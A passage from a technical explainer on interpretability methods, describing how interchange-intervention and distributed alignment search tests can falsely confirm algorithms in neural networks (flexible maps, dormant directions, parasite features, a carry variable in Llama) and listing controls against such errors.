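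When several explanations remain, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. For circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs find. This removes much of the noise, but if a network has three interchangeable paths and each run keeps a different one, the majority vote discards all three.

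## How a false description can pass

A false description can also pass because the test itself produces part of the result. If the alignment map in an interchange intervention is flexible enough, the map can compute the answer itself. Even a simple map can create activations that the network never produces on its own, or connect two unrelated directions.

### Maps that fit any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually learns a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* considers what happens if the map can be any invertible function. It proves that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

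- One can list all the possible inputs, as one can list all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with one neuron per variable in the right order and a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. For the carry, it works roughly like this:

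1. A list of inputs gives a list of ordinary activation vectors. There are far more real numbers than entries in any list, so the map can give each vector a different number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then works like a serial number that identifies the whole input.
2. Choose one coordinate to be the carry, and swap its value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64. One coordinate now identifies 18 + 11, and the others identify 27 + 64.
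3. This combination is enough to work out that the algorithm would answer 81. No ordinary run produces it, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for. We choose an unused activation vector that makes the rest of the network output 81.
4. Do the same for every other combination. Each answer has infinitely many suitable vectors, more than any list could contain, so there is always an unused one.

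The map is therefore a huge lookup table. It contains the result of every swap, and the network only reads that result out, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100% whether or not the network has a carry.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. To test this, the researchers repeated the original DAS experiment on hierarchical equality, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network. Rotations had failed in the third layer, but this more flexible map gave close to perfect IIA in every layer. The test therefore no longer showed where the network combines the two comparisons. The most flexible maps also exceeded 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

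Another experiment used networks with a known algorithm. The expression (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R) always has the same value as Q AND (P OR R), but the intermediate values differ. The researchers trained one network to store the intermediate values of the first form and another to store those of the second. When the maps were rotations, the right form had an IIA of about 100% in both networks in the layer that stored these values, while the wrong form had about 75% in one and 65% in the other. With flexible maps, the two forms had almost the same IIA.

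For the indirect object task, the proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. A flexible map reached 100% IIA on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The model with 410 million parameters became able to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The IIA of a rotation rose roughly as this ability developed, while the IIA of an eight-layer flexible map was almost perfect from the start.

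The test sentences in this experiment were new, but they reused names from the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the flexible map still worked perfectly on the trained network but no longer worked on the random one. The map for the random network had probably learned something about particular names instead of a general rule.

Allowing only rotations avoids the worst of this problem, but a rotation will miss a carry if Llama 3.1 8B stores it in a nonlinear form. A map flexible enough to find that carry might also find one that isn't there. The paper calls this the non-linear representation dilemma and offers no general rule for how flexible a map should be. Researchers who train classifiers to read information from activations faced the same choice earlier and never settled it.

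### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. On an early account, a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the steps match. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that if any mapping is allowed, almost anything implements almost any computation. For example, a rock passes through a series of states as it warms up. Someone could label four of them "ones sum", "carry", "ones digit" and "tens part" and claim that the rock adds 27 and 64. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect these "triviality arguments" to the new theorem.

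David Chalmers replied that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the computation. This excludes the rock, because changing its "carry" state wouldn't change its "tens part" in the right way. Causal abstraction has much the same requirement, but according to the theorem, every network that solves a task can meet it for every algorithm. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider the theorem a stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

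In reply, they accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is contrived, because the map still gives a researcher control. It specifies how to change the network to get each result the algorithm predicts, and how to change one variable without disturbing the others. But they think a contrived map lacks explanatory value. A good explanation helps predict what a network will do on untested inputs, after further training, or on a task that nobody has defined precisely.

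One example is a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with pictures of shapes and faces. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. Similarly, if Llama computes a carry when it adds, a map learned from sums like "27 + 64" should still work on a question about prices, whereas a lookup table would fail because it has no entries for such questions.

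One reason to prefer linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read information stored along a direction, so a variable found there is more likely to be one the network also uses on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues don't treat this preference as a fixed rule, and expect the right limits on maps to differ between systems and tasks.

The experiment with new names supports their emphasis on generalisation. Their account of how hard contrived maps are to find is less convincing. They write that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem promises. This was true for one equality-task algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, but such networks reached 100% on the random Pythia models. Their reply also makes "implements" a very weak word, because without a limit on the map, saying that Llama implements the carry algorithm adds almost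 nothing to saying that it gets the sums right.

### Activations that never occur naturally

A map as simple as a rotation can produce a false result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes such an illusion. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, it combines two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it doesn't separate the inputs, but moving the activation along it would change the output.

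Suppose one component of an addition network has two neurons. The first is 1 on sums with a carry and −1 on other sums, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second is always 0, though a later part of the network would add ten to the answer if it were 1 and subtract ten if it were −1. The network gets the carry it uses from somewhere else. A researcher then swaps only the activation along the direction halfway between the two neurons, with 18 + 11 as the source.

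| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 91 |
| 18 + 11, unchanged | −1 | 0 | 29 |
| 27 + 64, both neurons swapped | −1 | 0 | 91 |
| 27 + 64, only the diagonal swapped | 0 | −1 | 81 |

The diagonal swap gives the answer that the carry algorithm predicts, as does every other diagonal swap, so IIA is 100% even though the component plays no part in addition. Swapping the whole component leaves the answer at 91, which reveals the problem. The diagonal swap works only because it sets the second neuron to a value it never has in an ordinary run.

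Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction isn't suspicious just because part of it has no effect. Suppose both neurons are 1 on sums with a carry and −1 on other sums, and the later part still depends only on the second neuron. The component now stores the carry along the diagonal, even though the first neuron has no effect on the later part. A rule that rejected every swap with an ineffective part would reject this one too. Unlike in the earlier case, the second neuron here changes in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues also questioned how often the illusion arises in practice.

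### Harmless and harmful departures

Unnatural activations are common, whether or not they matter. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Enough swaps like this will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

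Grant and colleagues also compared altered activations with natural ones for three methods, including a version of DAS applied to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The activations differed measurably in each case. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the original conclusions wrong, because some differences are harmless.

A departure $v$ is harmless to a later computation $\psi$ if adding it makes no difference to any activation $x$ in the relevant set $X$:

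$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X.$$

In the made-up network from the ablation tests, the carry component's activation is normally 6 or 4. An activation of 6.4 never occurs naturally, but for 27 + 64 it makes the tens part 9.2, which still rounds to the usual 9. An activation of 8 makes the tens part 10, so the answer becomes 101 instead of 91.

Other harmful cases are harder to notice. A swap can activate a hidden pathway, a set of components that ordinary inputs never use, which might happen to produce the predicted answer. A swap can also change the network's behaviour in ways that the tested prompts don't reveal. Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A departure that changes an intermediate layer without changing the output could mislead someone studying that layer, but may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the answer.

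Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding a penalty for altered activations that depart from natural ones. In the same 7-billion-parameter setting, the penalty reduced these departures without making the swaps less accurate. A modified penalty also improved results on new kinds of input in small synthetic tasks. But the penalty treats harmless and harmful departures alike, so it doesn't show whether a given swap succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

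### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Researchers need cases where the answer is known to score methods for detecting such successes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created these cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the models chose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other they chose "he" or "she".

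Each hidden pathway consists of units that respond to activity along a direction $u$ in a later layer. If $x$ is the input to that layer, a unit's activation is

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

where $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value that $u \cdot x$ reaches on any of the benchmark's prompts. The unit is therefore always off in normal use, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the activity past $b$ turns it on. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off and repeat a successful intervention. If the answer changed back, the success had depended on the wrong mechanism.

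They tested how well different detectors ranked these false successes above genuine ones. The obvious detector measures how far the inserted activation is from the nearest natural one. Their own method restricts every later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A stricter version first moves each layer's activity closer to patterns seen in similar ordinary runs. The table gives scores for Pythia-6.9B on the pronoun task, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

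| Where the hidden pathway sends its signal | Distance from natural activations | Restricting later neurons | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One existing neuron | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 128 existing neurons, each within its natural range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Distance did worse than chance on the pronoun task in all four models, so the false successes tended to start from more natural activations than the genuine ones. This pattern may partly reflect the mix of interventions, since some pushed activations several times further than a normal swap. But the result shows that an inserted activation can look ordinary and still produce the right answer for the wrong reason.

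The high scores in the first row are weak evidence for the new method. Restricting a unit that is always off in ordinary runs switches it off, which is nearly the same operation Liu and Chen used to label the case. They treat this row as a sanity check. The last row is the hardest test because the neurons look unusual only in combination. The stricter version helped there in both Pythia models but was no better than chance for Qwen on pronouns.

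Learning a direction makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained the first three kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task got more than half of their effect from those pathways. Even when they barred DAS from the directions the model really used, it found swaps that worked, mostly through the planted pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways from nearly all to under 5%, but it didn't remove the false successes that occurred when they barred DAS from the real directions.

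These results show that DAS will use a hidden pathway if there is one, but they don't show that real models contain many. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons having activity outside their usual range. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common the illusion is, although the check can't rule out pathways that keep every neuron within its range. In unmodified Qwen, about 30% of the successes on the verb task depended on such activity, but only for the version of DAS that had to avoid the main directions.

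### Parasite features

A map can also create a false variable without a dormant direction, by joining two real but causally unrelated directions. One separates the inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. Sutter and colleagues call this kind of false variable a parasite feature.

The first example is a made-up grammatical rule in which the gender of the subject determines the number of the verb, as in "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". Neither English nor a competent language model follows this rule. But suppose we add a neuron to the model that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and connect it to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A map can now use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping activations along this halfway direction turns a difference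 in gender into a change along the number direction, so giving "man" the value from "woman" makes the model produce "are".

Real models don't need the extra neuron, because they often have some direction that separates subjects by gender. That direction can even have a use elsewhere, such as choosing a pronoun. The number direction is also active in ordinary sentences, so a swap may leave the model in a state that it normally reaches only from other inputs. Parasite features are therefore a broader category than the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, and are harder to detect by looking for unusual activations.

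### Why a linear map is enough

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activation vectors for the base and the source, swapping one coordinate of the map gives

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w.$$

The map reads a difference along $r$ and writes it along $w$. In a rotation, these have to be the same direction. A general linear map only needs $r \cdot w = 1$, so it can read one direction and write mostly to another. Let $d$ be the direction that separates the inputs and $s$ the one that steers the output, each of length 1. If they are perpendicular, we can set

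$$r = d, \qquad w = d + \lambda s,$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the map amplifies the difference.

For example, suppose sums with a carry are close to 1 along $d$ and other sums are close to −1. Suppose also that all ordinary sums are close to 0 along $s$, and that the answer drops by ten when the value along $s$ is below −2 and rises by ten when it is above 2. Let 27 + 64 be at 1 along $d$ and 0 along $s$, and let $\lambda = 2$.

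| Source | Its position along $d$ | Change along $s$ | Answer for 27 + 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 + 15 (carry) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 (no carry) | −1 | −4 | 81 |

Both answers match the carry algorithm, although the network never uses $d$ to set $s$. For this to work on every pair, $\lambda$ has to be large enough to push the activation over the threshold when the carries differ, and small enough to leave it alone when they agree:

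$$\frac{m + t}{2c} < \lambda < \frac{g}{q}.$$

Here $t$ is the threshold along $s$, $m$ is the largest ordinary activation along $s$, and $g$ is the smallest distance between an ordinary activation and the threshold. Along $d$, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, each at least $c$ away, and inputs in the same class differ by at most $q$. A suitable $\lambda$ exists whenever the left side is smaller than the right. In words, the inputs should form two tight, well-separated groups along $d$, and ordinary activations should stay away from the threshold along $s$. The theorem also covers non-perpendicular directions, as long as they aren't parallel.

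A similar theorem holds for rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify anything. The theorem requires $c$ to be larger than $m + t$, which isn't true in this example. Rotations are therefore safer than general linear maps, but not completely safe.

Both proofs also rely on an unstated assumption that the network gives the algorithm's answer before any intervention. They need this because a swap between two inputs in the same class should leave the answer unchanged. Llama meets this condition for addition, but no competent model meets it for the gender rule, because a competent model answers "is" after "the woman". The evidence for that example therefore has to come from experiments.

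Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and swaps one of those two. In its best result on Qwen2-1.5B, this map multiplied the odds of the verb form required by the gender rule by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps multiplied the odds by about 12. One explanation is that rotations found a parasite feature there too, but Sutter and colleagues leave this open.

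The same kind of map also worked on reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". It used the topic, food or entertainment, to control whether Llama 3.1 8B called the review positive or negative. On average, swaps between topics made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. The topic words and adjectives in the test were not in the map's training data, so the false variable generalised to new words.

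### The carry in Llama

The carry is a more difficult case because it is reasonable to think that a model uses one when it adds. Searches with plain rotations had not reliably found a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. With the extra linear step, swaps at layer 20 gave the right answer at least 96.6% of the time on new pairs of sums. Taken alone, this result would look like the missing evidence for a carry variable.

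Sutter and colleagues then trained the map to produce effects that no addition algorithm would have. When the carry changed, the map had to change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. With a target of 3, for example, giving 27 + 64 the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 88. Each of the nine versions also worked at least 96.6% of the time. The activations evidently contain a direction that separates sums with a carry from other sums, and the map can connect it to almost any change in the answer. Success with 10 is therefore not good evidence that Llama uses a carry.

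Deleting the two-dimensional subspace found with the map lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. If the subspace found with the map were the only source of the carry, accuracy could have fallen to around 55%, the share of sums without a carry.

Self-repair weakens this result, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, because a backup may have supplied the carry after the deletion. Such a backup would have to respond to a missing carry but not to a wrong one, since nothing corrected the answer after the swaps. A second copy that was always active would probably have interfered with the swaps too, unless the map amplified the change enough to overwhelm that copy. The deletion is good evidence that addition doesn't depend on this subspace alone, but it doesn't show that the network doesn't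 use the subspace.

The geometry of the subspace provides separate evidence. Sutter and colleagues treated it as a flat map, moved prompts to points across it, and recorded how the answer changed at each point. For a genuine variable, ordinary inputs should already lie in the region that produces their own output. When they mapped subject number in Pythia 1B using normal English sentences, they found singular subjects in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones.

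For the carry, by contrast, sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups were in a region where the answer didn't change. The answer rose or fell by ten only if a prompt moved far enough along the other diagonal. The gender rule produced the same pattern. Sutter and colleagues take this right angle between the direction that separates the groups and the direction that changes the answer as a sign of a parasite feature.

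The angle is probably the less reliable part of this diagnostic, because a linear map can change the picture's angles but can't move a point from one region into another. The position of the two groups also suggests a simple further test. Swapping both coordinates of 27 + 64 moves it to where the sums without a carry lie. That spot is in the unchanged region, so the answer should stay at 91, although swapping only one coordinate gives 81. The component with two neurons and a dormant direction behaved the same way.

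None of this shows that Llama has no carry, only that this map didn't find one.

### Controls for a swap test

Each of these failures requires a different control. The table shows how each control applies to a claim that a network stores the carry along some direction.

| Control | How to use it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Train the same kind of map on a copy with random weights. Its IIA should be no better than that of a swap with no effect. | A parasite feature may use directions that only a trained network has. |
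| Restricted map | Start with a rotation, and report how IIA changes as the map becomes more flexible. | Rotations can produce illusions, and can miss a nonlinear carry. |
| Held-out inputs | Test the map on new digits, wordings and kinds of question. | The false link between topic and sentiment worked on new words. |
| Distribution check | Check whether later neurons stay within their usual ranges for sums with the same answer. | A hidden pathway may use an unusual combination of ordinary values. |
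| Necessity test | Delete the direction and see whether sums with a carry fail more often than after a random deletion. | A backup can make a genuine carry look unnecessary. |

The choice of held-out data matters most when the map is flexible. On the random Pythia models, the map still passed when tested on new sentences with familiar names, but it failed on new names. For addition, a better test would leave some pairs of ones digits, such as 7 and 4, out of training completely and check whether the map puts them in the right class. Holding out random sums wouldn't be enough, because the training set would still contain almost every pair.

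Two further controls follow from the experiments on Llama. One is to swap the whole subspace as well as the chosen direction, since a genuine carry should transfer in both cases. The other is to give the search a deliberately false target, such as changing the answer by 3. This second control needs one more training run of the same size, which takes about an hour and a half per layer on the hardware Sutter and colleagues used.
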